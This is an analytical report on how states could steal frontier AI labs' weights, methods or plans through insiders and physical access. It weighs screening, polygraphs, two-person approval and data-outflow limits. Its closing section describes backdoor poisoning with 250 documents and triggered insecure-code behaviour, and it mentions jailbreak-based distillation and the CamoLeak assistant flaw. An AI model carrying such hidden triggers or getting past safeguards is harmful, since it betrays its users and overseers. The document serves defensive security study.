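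Macrakis makes the stronger claim that copying kept East Germany behind. Easy access to secrets discouraged the country from paying for its own research, so it always trailed those it copied. Harvard Magazine's *The Seductions of Snooping* quotes her conclusion: "A scientific establishment based on pirated and cloned technology can never be a leader."

The productivity study supports part of this. Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In electronics, the Stasi's main target by far, East German productivity fell from about 21% of the West German level in 1972 to 19% in 1989. But Glitz and Meyersson estimate that it would have fallen to about 15% without the spying, even if East Germany had done more research. Across all industries, the extra research would have made up only about a quarter of what the country would have lost by giving up espionage.

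That last estimate is imprecise, and it assumes that patents measure research well. It also cannot show what East Germany might have achieved by spending two decades building a different kind of electronics industry, which is closer to Macrakis's alternative. Still, the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Macrakis judges the spying by whether it made East Germany a leader, while the economists judge it by whether the country would have been poorer without it. When their study came out, she said it quantified her own findings, according to Georgia Tech's *Cold War Espionage Paid Off* (2017). Meyersson told *Science* that espionage was "a way to keep up", not a way to become a world leader.

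Espionage was apparently a cheap way for East Germany to keep up. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the benefit in 1988 was about 7.3 billion West German marks. The last head of East Germany's foreign intelligence service said its annual operating budget in the late 1980s was 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. That budget probably leaves out many costs, such as what factories spent trying to copy stolen technology, but the benefit could be far smaller than the estimate and still exceed the total cost.

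### Knowledge that is not in the files

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but cannot fully write down, such as knowing from experience which odd result to ignore. People usually learn it by working with someone who already has it. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser and found that none had succeeded from written instructions alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

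Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the same argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which drew partly on interviews with weapons designers. Computer simulations left a good deal uncertain, so designers relied on judgement that took years to acquire. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that the world would partly lose the ability to make the weapons if design work stopped and the last experienced designers died. They also pointed out that countries with good information about earlier bombs still took years to build their own. Britain's took from 1947 to 1952, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

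Part of that delay came from having to make plutonium rather than from a lack of tacit knowledge. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. In under three years they produced a design that experts thought credible. This suggests that able people can recover much of the missing knowledge on paper, though these physicists never had to build anything.

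Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli extended the argument to modern weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), arguing that weapons have become so complex that imitation is much harder than it was a century ago. Imperial Germany quickly matched Britain's new battleships before the First World War. China had far more access to foreign technology, including through hacking, yet struggled to match the American F-22 fighter with its own J-20, which entered service with Russian engines. A modern fighter depends on thousands of small solutions to problems that designers meet only when they try to build one.

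Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh challenged this argument in the same journal later in 2019. The main difficulty is that one kind of aircraft may not show much about military technology in general. An imitator does not always need to match the best product, since a cheaper missile may be enough to keep a better fighter away. Software and commercial technology may also spread more easily than jet engines. China's delay was not permanent either, as it has since put its own engines in the J-20.

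A human source can reduce the problem, because an engineer who changes sides brings some of his tacit knowledge and can answer questions about the rest. Khan could do this for Pakistan, but a hacker who copied the same drawings could not have.

### Weights and insights as loot

Model weights and algorithmic insights meet the four premises in very different ways.

| | Model weights | Algorithmic insights |
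|---|---|---|
| Getting the material | A very large file on closely watched machines | A document, some code or an idea that someone remembers |
| Completeness | The thief can check by running the model | A missing step may go unnoticed for months |
| Understanding | Enough to run the model, more to change it | Enough to adapt a method to different models and data |
| Means | Chips to run the model | Chips, data and engineers to train new ones |
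| Useful life | Until the thief has a better model | From weeks to years, sometimes across several generations of models |

Stolen weights avoid the manufacturing problem that defeated East Germany's chip makers. A copied model is already the finished product and can easily be copied again, whereas a chip design is useful only to someone who can manufacture the chip. A thief without the original software would still have to write his own, and a model designed for one company's chips may run badly on another's. But companies already run large models that others have published, so the skills needed are no longer rare. A state without enough chips to serve millions of users could still run a stolen model for a few important tasks.

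A stolen model, however, quickly becomes outdated. Better algorithms make computing go about three times as far each year, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Together, these increase effective training compute roughly fifteenfold a year, or nearly fourfold in six months. If those rates continue, a model stolen today will be well behind the best ones within months. It will still have the abilities it had when it was stolen, though, and a model that is good at finding software flaws could do a lot of damage before anyone fixes them.

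An algorithmic insight is more like a centrifuge drawing, because the thief still has to build something with it. A state without large computing centres or experienced researchers would be in Libya's position, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that it could sell the insight to someone better equipped. A method that saves computing may be especially valuable to a capable recipient that is short of chips.

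According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek has trained models that compete with leading American ones on several tests, using about a tenth of the computing power. DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts think it spent well over $500 million on hardware. Engineers who can do this would probably understand a stolen training method without much help. They might also have found it themselves a few months later, which limits what the theft is worth.

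Whether a state gains more from stealing weights or insights therefore depends on how far behind it is. A state with no good model of its own would gain most from weights, because it could use them at once and might never have built anything comparable. A state whose best model is six months behind would gain only about six months from stolen weights, and would lose even that if it fell behind again, so insights would probably serve it better. In East Germany, too, stolen know-how helped most in the industries that were already close to their Western counterparts. But the East German figures also suggest that only a few stolen insights would matter much, so such a state would want a source who could keep supplying them.

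## Screening and counterintelligence: what they catch and what they cost

A source who supplies a lab's methods for years works among colleagues the whole time, so his employer has many chances to catch him. Employers screen applicants to keep such people out and monitor staff to find those already inside. Counterintelligence, the work of uncovering and stopping foreign spies, is mostly a government job, though governments often need the employer's help.

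### How known operations came to light

The table counts the operations described above that targeted an organisation and led to a conviction, a criminal charge or the recovery of equipment. It leaves out operations where the public record does not explain how they were discovered.

| How it came to light | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Police or counterintelligence operation | 9 | Xu Yanjun; Tai Shen Kuo's group; Aleksei Vasilev; Dickson Yeo; the ten Russian illegals; Ji Chaoqun; Chi Mak; Christina Chapman's scheme; the GRU team in The Hague |
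| Tip or warning | 3 | The Moscow typewriters; Safran's office in Suzhou; the offer at Tesla |
| The spy's own publicity or carelessness | 2 | Linwei Ding; Johanna Olbrich |
| Monitoring, or a find on the premises | 2 | The Great Seal; the recorder at OpenAI |
| Background check or polygraph | 0 | None |

Police rarely publish their first lead, so some of the nine cases in the top row may have begun with a tip. The FBI came across Kuo only by chance. The zero is also weaker evidence against screening than it looks, because rejected applicants seldom become court cases. But sixteen operations either got past screening or never faced any, and the companies' own monitoring or staff first exposed very few of them.

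### Background checks

A background check compares an applicant's claims with the records of universities, employers, courts and creditors. It works best against people who have lied about their past or been in trouble before. Ji had a real degree and no criminal record, and Chapman's workers used the clean records of real Americans. A check also goes out of date, and a later one can miss what has changed. James Fondren regained his Top Secret clearance in 2001, four years after he began selling papers to Kuo.

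There is some evidence that government vetting works. For example, Chapman's workers generally failed to get jobs at federal agencies. The Army's questions did not expose Ji's contacts with the MSS, but prosecutors could charge him for his false answers. Private employers benefit less from such questions because lying on a company's job application is not usually a federal crime.

Some companies buy outside help with screening. CTech's *Tech titans tighten security as Chinese espionage escalates* describes a system from the Utah company Strider Technologies that gathers information on how foreign intelligence services recruit. If the system flags an employee, the employer can look into the person's relatives, foreign finances and travel. Many honest people would fail this check, because it is normal for a Chinese-born engineer to have parents in China and visit them.

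### The polygraph's arithmetic

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical test of 10,000 US government employees, ten of them spies. Examiners can make the test sensitive, to catch most of the spies, or strict about whom it flags, to spare most of the loyal staff. The last two rows follow from the report's figures.

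| | Sensitive test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.08% |

The sensitive test wrongly fails 16% of loyal employees. Because there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, the false alarms outnumber the real ones by 200 to one. The strict test fails far fewer people but misses eight of the ten spies. An employee chosen at random had a 0.1% chance of being a spy before the test, and passing the strict version lowers that chance only slightly. An AI lab with 2,000 employees and one spy could expect the sensitive test to fail about 320 innocent people and still have a one-in-five chance of missing the spy.

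The committee thought even these results were too favourable. It had assumed an accuracy of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and believed real screening would be less accurate. All 57 studies it used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. Someone who stole a file yesterday knows he did it, but an honest employee asked during screening whether he has "ever" revealed anything to an unauthorised person may be unsure. Spies may also train themselves to control their reactions. Some evidence suggested that truthful members of stigmatised groups can react as liars are expected to, which would be a serious flaw in a test used on Chinese-born researchers.

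The committee accepted that polygraphs may deter some spies and prompt confessions because people believe they work. It advised agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department's testing programme shrank from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500. Testing fewer people produces fewer false accusations, but each accusation is more likely to be correct only if spies are more common among those still tested. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private American employers from screening staff with polygraphs.

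### Three spies and leakers with clearances

Aldrich Ames passed CIA polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 while he was working for Moscow. A small team of colleagues eventually noticed that large deposits in his bank account followed his meetings with a Soviet diplomat.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001, and the bureau never gave him a polygraph. He searched its case files for signs that anyone suspected him. The FBI identified him only after it paid a former Russian intelligence officer for material from Moscow's file on Hanssen. Before that, its main suspect was Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA officer whom investigators went on suspecting even after he passed a polygraph.

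Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor with a Top Secret clearance, copied a large number of classified documents, gave them to journalists in 2013, and then identified himself publicly. There is no good public evidence that a foreign service directed him, so his case is about controls on insiders rather than recruitment.

These cases show how much a single cleared insider can take. Vetting may still be useful, because nobody knows how many spies the agencies would have had without it. A company would struggle to use the methods that caught Ames and Hanssen, since it can't normally read an employee's bank statements or buy files from a Russian officer.

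### Watching staff, and requiring a second person

Google's monitoring did not detect Ding's uploads until a year and a half after the first one. Its stored logs were more useful than its alerts, because investigators could use them to trace the earlier uploads once they had another reason to look.

Thieves are rare and researchers move large files for good reasons every day, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch a careful thief will also flag many honest employees. Monitoring also does little good if the person doing it is the spy, as Gu Gen allegedly was at Safran's Suzhou office.

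Under two-person approval, nobody can perform a sensitive action, such as copying model weights, until a colleague agrees. The NSA announced such a rule for its system administrators after Snowden's leak. The possible gain can be calculated from Nevo's illustration, in which 50 people have access and each has a 98% chance of being honest. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them is dishonest, but only a 26% chance that at least two are. To defeat the rule, those two would also have to find each other or have the same handler.

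Approvals are weaker than this in practice because colleagues do each other favours. Someone scanned Ding's badge for him on three days while he was in China. A busy approver may also click "yes" without looking. The rule protects weights much better than insights, because a researcher can remember a training method without anyone's approval.

### Office sweeps and official warnings

The evidence on sweeps is mostly anecdotal. Technicians found the Great Seal bug because they searched while the Soviets had the radio beam that powered it switched on, but searches of the Moscow embassy missed the bugged typewriters for years. A device that only stores sound on a memory card sends no radio signal, so finding it takes a physical search. OpenAI's staff apparently found theirs within about two days. A sweep can show only that a room was clean that day, and an employee who knows the schedule can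 bring a device in afterwards.

A government warning can give a company information it could not get itself. But Gu allegedly passed word of the American warning about Safran's network to the MSS, and the hackers began covering their tracks within hours. Warnings therefore need to go to very few people at first, preferably not those who run the affected system. Companies also depend on officials choosing to warn them, and officials did not warn Nvidia's chief executive.

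### What AI labs have done

In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google, OpenAI and others were screening applicants and employees more strictly for fear of Chinese espionage. PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* adds that venture capital firms such as Sequoia had urged companies they invested in to do the same.

Lab security seems to have had gaps. The same month, The Washington Times (2024) described an inquiry by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies. Unnamed insiders told the firm that lab employees took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. One lab's security official reportedly dismissed the possibility of Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own. That is poor reasoning, since a thief doesn't need to publish what he stole.

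OpenAI tightened its security further in 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relays the Financial Times' unnamed sources, it vetted staff more thoroughly, required fingerprint scans for some labs and cut parts of its infrastructure off from outside networks. It also used "tenting", as it had with its o1 model in 2024, which let only people admitted to a project see its code or discuss it. Tenting made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "You either had everything or nothing," one person said, though the company later became more selective about what it shared with whom.

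Tenting is a sensible defense against the theft of insights because it reduces what any one employee can give away. It would have done little about the recorder in the conference room, where people from many projects met. Even if the charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan is true, better screening might have found nothing when he joined OpenAI, since prosecutors say he made recordings long after he was hired.

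When Anthropic adopted a security standard called ASL-3 in May 2025, it was open about the standard's limits and did not claim that it would stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. In April 2026, Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks asked nine AI companies how they vetted and monitored staff with special access. They also asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed and how many of them could access model weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026).

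### How much help the government can give

At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, former officials argued that agencies should do more to protect AI companies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, as saying that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at companies with frontier models. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the fight against terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought AI could help detect human intelligence operations. In Defense One's account, the witnesses discussed priorities and did not identify a spy at any lab.

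David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, made more specific proposals at a later hearing. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, he asks the government to give labs classified threat intelligence, a named contact, and help with investigations and vetting. In return, labs would have to meet serious standards for monitoring staff and controlling access. He cites Ding's conviction for economic espionage as a warning, although the judge threw out that part of the verdict in August.

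President Trump had already ordered some of this. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. These "may include" intelligence on threats, help with vetting staff and better physical security for data centres. That part of the memorandum gives no role to the FBI, which investigates spies inside the United States. Defense One notes that the White House has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one it ordered for quantum research.

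The FBI may have little counterintelligence capacity to spare. NPR's *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (2026) cites five unnamed people who say that counterintelligence squads in many of the bureau's 56 field offices have filled only 50% to 60% of their posts. They say managers have moved agents and analysts to violent crime and immigration. The FBI calls this false and says its counterintelligence task forces have grown to more than 1,500 people, including staff from other agencies. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because the task forces may have added outside staff even as the squads lost FBI agents.

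Other evidence makes a shortage plausible. The Bulwark's *The FBI Spent a Generation Relearning How to Catch Spies*, which is hostile to the bureau's current leadership, cites data obtained by Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, showing that nearly a quarter of all agents had been moved to immigration enforcement. In August, the House Intelligence Committee (2026), which has a Republican chairman, called American counterintelligence "outdated and outmatched". It traced the problem to the shift towards counterterrorism two decades ago and complained that agencies measure success by prosecutions, which come after the damage is done.

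The size of any backlog is harder to establish. Nicholas Eftimiades told the committee that the FBI opens about 730 China cases a year and is thousands behind, but his figures cover only cases opened, not those closed. FBI director Kash Patel says the bureau has arrested more spies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea than ever before, a claim NPR could not verify. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told NPR that arrests are a poor measure because tracing a whole network may be the better result. Watching one suspected intelligence officer around the clock takes many people, and if nobody is available, a company may never hear about the suspect.

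### Who bears the cost

Suspicion harms foreign-born staff most, and AI labs depend heavily on them. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, estimated from papers at a leading 2022 conference that about 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, and about 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to birthplace, but the figures suggest that a rule based on nationality could affect many researchers.

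In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees in the United States, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The department cited a national security concern that it did not disclose. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide and restored access gradually after negotiations. Such an order also would not keep out an American spy, and Ames, Hanssen and Snowden were all born in the United States.

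There is some evidence of bias in espionage prosecutions beyond the collapsed case against Anming Hu. Andrew Chongseh Kim's *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021), written for the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, found that defendants with Asian names were less likely than others to be convicted of espionage or theft, but received longer sentences when they were. The lower conviction rate suggests that prosecutors charged some of them on weaker evidence, though cases with witnesses and records in China may also be harder to prove.

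Suspicion can drive people away. CTech warns that screening by origin breeds resentment and pushes staff towards other employers, but offers no data. Better evidence comes from a survey published in 2023 by Yu Xie and colleagues, in which most of the scientists of Chinese descent at American universities said they had thought about leaving the country. They were academics responding to government investigations, so the survey doesn't show how many AI engineers a company would lose by vetting its staff. A researcher who leaves may legally take his knowledge to China, which is a worse result for the lab than many of the thefts it fears.

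### The argument for clearances

Supporters of clearance-style vetting reply that frontier labs now hold secrets as valuable as those the government guards, and that it makes little sense to vet a Pentagon clerk more carefully than someone who can copy a frontier model. The government also has information that no employer can buy. An agency that knew of Ji's meetings with Xu, for instance, could have refused him access without explaining why.

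They can also argue that vetting individuals is fairer than excluding nationalities. Feith wants security to focus on conduct, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity while protecting civil liberties. A Chinese-born researcher who passes a careful investigation can point to the result if colleagues suspect him, an option the June order did not give him. The polygraph's failings don't undermine this argument, because a lab could drop the polygraph and keep the rest of the process.

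But secret information can be wrong, and employees can't correct it if they can't see it. Kelley's career in a vetted agency did not protect him. US security clearances also normally require citizenship, so extending them to a whole lab would exclude many of the people who do the research. Labs could avoid much of this harm by reserving government vetting for the few dozen people able to copy the weights, opening it to non-citizens and letting anyone it rejects appeal. This limited vetting would protect insights much less, because far more of the staff need to know them.

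## Could a state take a frontier AI lab's weights or methods this way?

The argument that a state could rob a frontier lab through human and close-access operations has five premises:

1. A capable state wants the material enough to mount the operation.
2. The state can reach someone with access who will help it, knowingly or not.
3. That person's access is sufficient.
4. Somebody can get the material out of the lab.
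5. All this happens before the lab discovers the operation or the material goes out of date.

The operation fails if any one of these is false, although the state might still succeed by hacking alone.

### Would a state bother, when cheaper routes exist?

There is good evidence that organisations in China want the capabilities of American models. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, issued a memorandum on distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that he accused entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

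But distillation is also a reason to doubt that a state would need spies, since it doesn't require bribing an employee or breaking into a building. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the campaigns used proxy accounts, which hide the real customer, and jailbreaking, which gets a model to ignore its restrictions. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts and exchanging more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, perhaps few enough for each to pass as an ordinary customer.

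Distillation has limits, however. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) cites Kratsios as saying that the copies do not reproduce the originals' full capabilities. According to ASIS International, they can appear to match the originals on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. A distiller also can't copy a model that the lab keeps to itself, and a model's answers reveal little about how the lab trained it. Distillation may also become harder to use. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a House bill that would authorise sanctions on those responsible. A committee advanced the bill the day before the memorandum.

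A state could also wait for open models, whose weights anyone can download. These have recently trailed the best closed models by perhaps six to twelve months. Waiting takes no effort, but the state can't choose what companies publish, and it may not want to wait if a rival's armed forces already have the better model.

Hiring a lab's staff is the best alternative for obtaining methods. A researcher who accepts a job abroad can explain what he knows and help to apply it. This may be legal unless he takes files or reveals trade secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees may not realise that something they know is proprietary. But his knowledge starts to go out of date once he leaves, and many researchers would refuse to work for a rival state at any salary.

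Cost might also lead a state with enough chips and engineers to train its own model instead of stealing one. RAND allows up to $1 billion for a single OC5 operation, more than three times the reported cost of training GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra together. That comparison overstates the cost of a theft, though, because intelligence services reuse their staff and tools, so one more target adds much less than the full amount.

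A state that only wants a good model therefore has little need for spies. It has the most reason to use them when it wants an unreleased model, an unpublished method, or a lab's plans.

### RAND's estimates of what would work

RAND's 2024 scores are the most systematic estimates of how likely human and physical methods are to work against a technology company. Each score stands for a range of probabilities that a single operation would succeed. The table groups vectors with identical scores. RAND gave OC1 and OC2 attackers a 20% or lower chance of success with every vector in the table except planted portable devices, which it put at 20–40%.

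| Vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation; extortion | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Access to devices elsewhere | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Organisationally approved access | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Candidate placement; organisational leverage; evasion of physical access controls | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
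| Planted portable devices | 60–80% | 60–80% | 60–80% |
| Direct access to systems | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Armed break-in | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Penetration of hardware security; side-channel attacks | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Military takeover | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% |

RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and only two were specialists in insider threats. RAND asked the experts for estimates, invited them to criticise tentative scores, and then held workshops to debate the scores. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors, and some gave ranges or descriptions instead of numbers, so the scores are rough averages. RAND overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when there was evidence that someone had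 already done it.

For these figures, RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with only basic security, plus whatever specific defence the attack was meant to defeat. It also counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if several obstacles remained. The figure of over 80% for bribery at OC5 is therefore the chance that a bribe would help the attacker towards the weights, not the chance that it would deliver a frontier model. If a theft required three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the whole operation would succeed about 34% of the time.

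The scores could also be too low. RAND expects states to have methods that its experts did not know about, and a state can try more than once. RAND expected that its score for distillation might change quickly, and that score already looks doubtful. In 2024 RAND gave OC4 attackers a 20–40% chance of success, but two years later the White House was accusing companies of distilling models on an industrial scale. The score and the accusation are not strictly comparable, since distilled copies are incomplete.

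Brass-Gershovich and colleagues scored the theft of insights separately, and their participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. But participants answered yes or no about each attack, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore show that most experts thought an attack was possible, which is little guide to how often it would work.

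### The odds of recruiting someone before somebody reports it

An intelligence service risks being reported each time it tries to recruit an employee. Suppose it approaches a lab's staff one at a time. Each person accepts with probability *p*, reports the approach with probability *r*, or does neither. The service continues until someone accepts or a report ends the operation.

The chance of success on the first approach is *p*. To succeed on the second, the service needs the first person to do neither, which has probability 1 − *p* − *r*, and the second person to accept. Adding up the chances for every possible number of approaches gives:

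*p* + (1 − *p* − *r*)*p* + (1 − *p* − *r*)²*p* + … = *p* / (*p* + *r*)

If 2% of the people approached accept and 30% report the approach, the chance that someone accepts before anyone reports is 0.02 / 0.32, or about 6%. The average operation would end after about three approaches. The 2% and 30% are illustrative, because nobody has published real figures for AI labs.

The other 68% neither accept nor report, so after each one the service can try again. The result depends heavily on how many people stay silent, as the table shows for an acceptance rate of 2%.

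| Share who report | Chance of acceptance first, no limit on approaches | Chance with 50 people to approach |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6% | 6% |
| 5% | 29% | 28% |
| 1% | 67% | 52% |
| None | 100% | 64% |

The 64% at the bottom right is Sella Nevo's two-thirds chance of a leak among 50 trusted people. His illustration therefore applies to a lab where the intelligence service can ask everyone and nobody reports being asked.

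Actual reporting rates may be low. The people who wrote papers for Dickson Yeo thought he was a client, so they saw no foreign approach to report. David Zheng did not tell GE about his invitation to China. A report also has to reach someone who acts on it. If 30% of employees report but only one report in ten leads the lab to warn its staff, the effective rate is 3% and the chance of a successful recruitment rises to 40%.

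A careful service would also choose whom to ask. If its officers could find people with a 20% chance of accepting, its chance of success would again be 40%, even if 30% of the people asked reported the approach. If ten services each ran a separate operation with a 6% chance of success, and a report of one did not stop the others, the chance of at least one success would be nearly half.

The model leaves out volunteers, who made up more than half of the American spies in Herbig's study and whom no service has to approach. But someone who seems to accept an approach may be working with the FBI, as Zheng was by the time Xu asked him for files. Colleagues can also report a spy later. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that there is a lot of evidence that people around a compromised employee usually suspect something, so a lab gains a great deal if they speak up.

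### Is one person's access enough?

A recruited employee may not have access to what the state wants. If most of a lab's staff can only send queries to its models, a typical researcher could not steal the weights. Server administrators could be more useful to the state, but there are fewer of them to approach, and the lab can watch them more closely.

An employee without full access can still help hackers get it, as Tian Xi allegedly did with one infected laptop at Safran's Suzhou office.

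A lab's own AI tools may also widen an employee's access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code could reveal restricted methods to someone who is not allowed to open the files. They cite CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that researchers demonstrated in 2025. It let attackers extract source code and access keys from private projects. An employee who simply asked such an assistant for secrets would leave a record of his questions, but the lab would have to recognise them as suspicious.

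Most researchers, however, know some methods that a rival would want. The main defence is to divide the work into compartments, as OpenAI did with its tenting. At the fourth of the five security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose, encryption separates the compartments, so a planted employee should be able to reach only one. Their strictest level would bar anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This is hard to reconcile with AI research, which often combines ideas from several projects.

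### Getting the material out

The size of the weights gives a lab its best chance to stop a theft, because the lab can cap how much data leaves the machines that store them. If the weights take up one terabyte and the cap is ten gigabytes a day, a thief who used the entire allowance would need 100 days. At one gigabyte a day, the theft would take almost three years.

Such limits are difficult to apply because a lab has to send out a lot of data to serve its customers. If 100 million people each received 2,000 words a day from its models, the text would come to about 1.2 terabytes, more than the weights in this example. A limit on the company's total traffic would therefore be useless. The lab would need separate limits for small groups of machines, and a way to check that the data leaving them is answers to customers.

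A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying data out on a storage drive. To prevent that, the lab has to control who can open its servers and what they can plug into them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a ban on removable storage at their third security level and checks on people leaving secure workspaces at their fourth.

Multi-person approval makes it harder for a single recruited employee to authorise a copy of the weights, but it works only if everyone has to go through it. An administrator who can change the approval system might give himself permission, and a hacker who exploits a flaw in the server bypasses approval entirely. The people who run the approval system should therefore not be able to change it alone.

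When Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 standard, it said that access to model weights required authorisation from two people and that it had introduced preliminary limits on outbound data, but it did not publish the limits. Public statements in 2026 give outsiders little basis for judging how strict such controls have become. In a 2026 study that sets out levels of protection for insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought it likely that many developers had already adopted the measures in the first two levels, or should want to. Approval by two people for access to the most sensitive insights comes only at the fourth level.

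Even strict limits would barely affect the theft of methods or plans, which can fit in an ordinary email or in somebody's memory.

### Finishing in time

A thief who copies the weights slowly needs to go unnoticed for a long time. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris about hackers linked to Russian intelligence who used a software company's updates to plant backdoors in 18,000 organisations. They chose more than 200 to exploit and went undetected for about 14 months. In that time, a thief limited to ten gigabytes a day could copy a one-terabyte model four times. At one gigabyte a day, he would have less than half of it, which would probably be of little use.

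Those hackers chose among thousands of victims, most of which were not expecting them. A frontier lab should notice sooner, but Google took a year and a half to detect Linwei Ding's first uploads of its files.

The weights will also be older by the time the thief has them all, though Nevo thinks a stolen model could still put the thief years ahead of where they would otherwise be.

### The argument for weights, methods and plans

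The five premises are not equally plausible for each asset.

| Premise | Weights | Methods | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state wants it enough | Mainly if the model is unreleased or the state has nothing close | Mainly if the state can already train strong models | Likely for any state that deals or competes with the lab |
| It can reach someone | Few suitable people | Many researchers, as well as former staff | Executives and their staff, lawyers, partners |
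| That person's access is enough | Rarely, without help from hackers or a second insider | Often, for one part of the work | Often, for one subject |
| Somebody can get it out | Hard if the lab enforces its limits | Easy | Easy |
| It arrives in time | Only if a long copy goes unnoticed | Often, but some insights last only weeks | Until the launch, deal or decision |

The case that a state could steal weights this way is weakest on whether it could get them out of the lab. A single recruited employee would probably fail if the lab kept the weights on a few machines and strictly limited outbound data. A top-priority state operation that combined an insider with skilled hackers could plausibly succeed, especially if the lab had made exceptions to those limits for convenience. No state is publicly known to have done this, so the judgement depends on operations against other targets and on expert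 opinion.

Methods are much easier to take than weights. The main doubt is whether a state would learn anything it could not get by hiring researchers or waiting for publication. A determined intelligence service with several years would probably obtain some valuable methods from a lab with only ordinary corporate security. It would be much less likely to get everything needed to reproduce the lab's best model, because no single employee knows it all.

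Plans are the easiest target. If prosecutors are right, one engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, recorded dozens of OpenAI's meetings with simple equipment, whether or not a state was involved. Their value is less certain, since a recorded discussion may be out of date within a week.

### Sabotage and hidden behaviour

A state may want to damage or manipulate a lab's model instead of stealing it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might write insecure code only when it detects that it is working on an American government project. Standard tests can find a drop in ability fairly easily, but they may miss a hidden behaviour if they don't trigger it.

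Either aim requires the attacker to get something into the lab, so limits on outbound data don't help. The attacker may not need anyone inside, because labs train their models on huge amounts of public text and he can publish harmful examples where a lab is likely to collect them. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also report that a lone security researcher planted text in public code repositories that later let users get around the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1 model.

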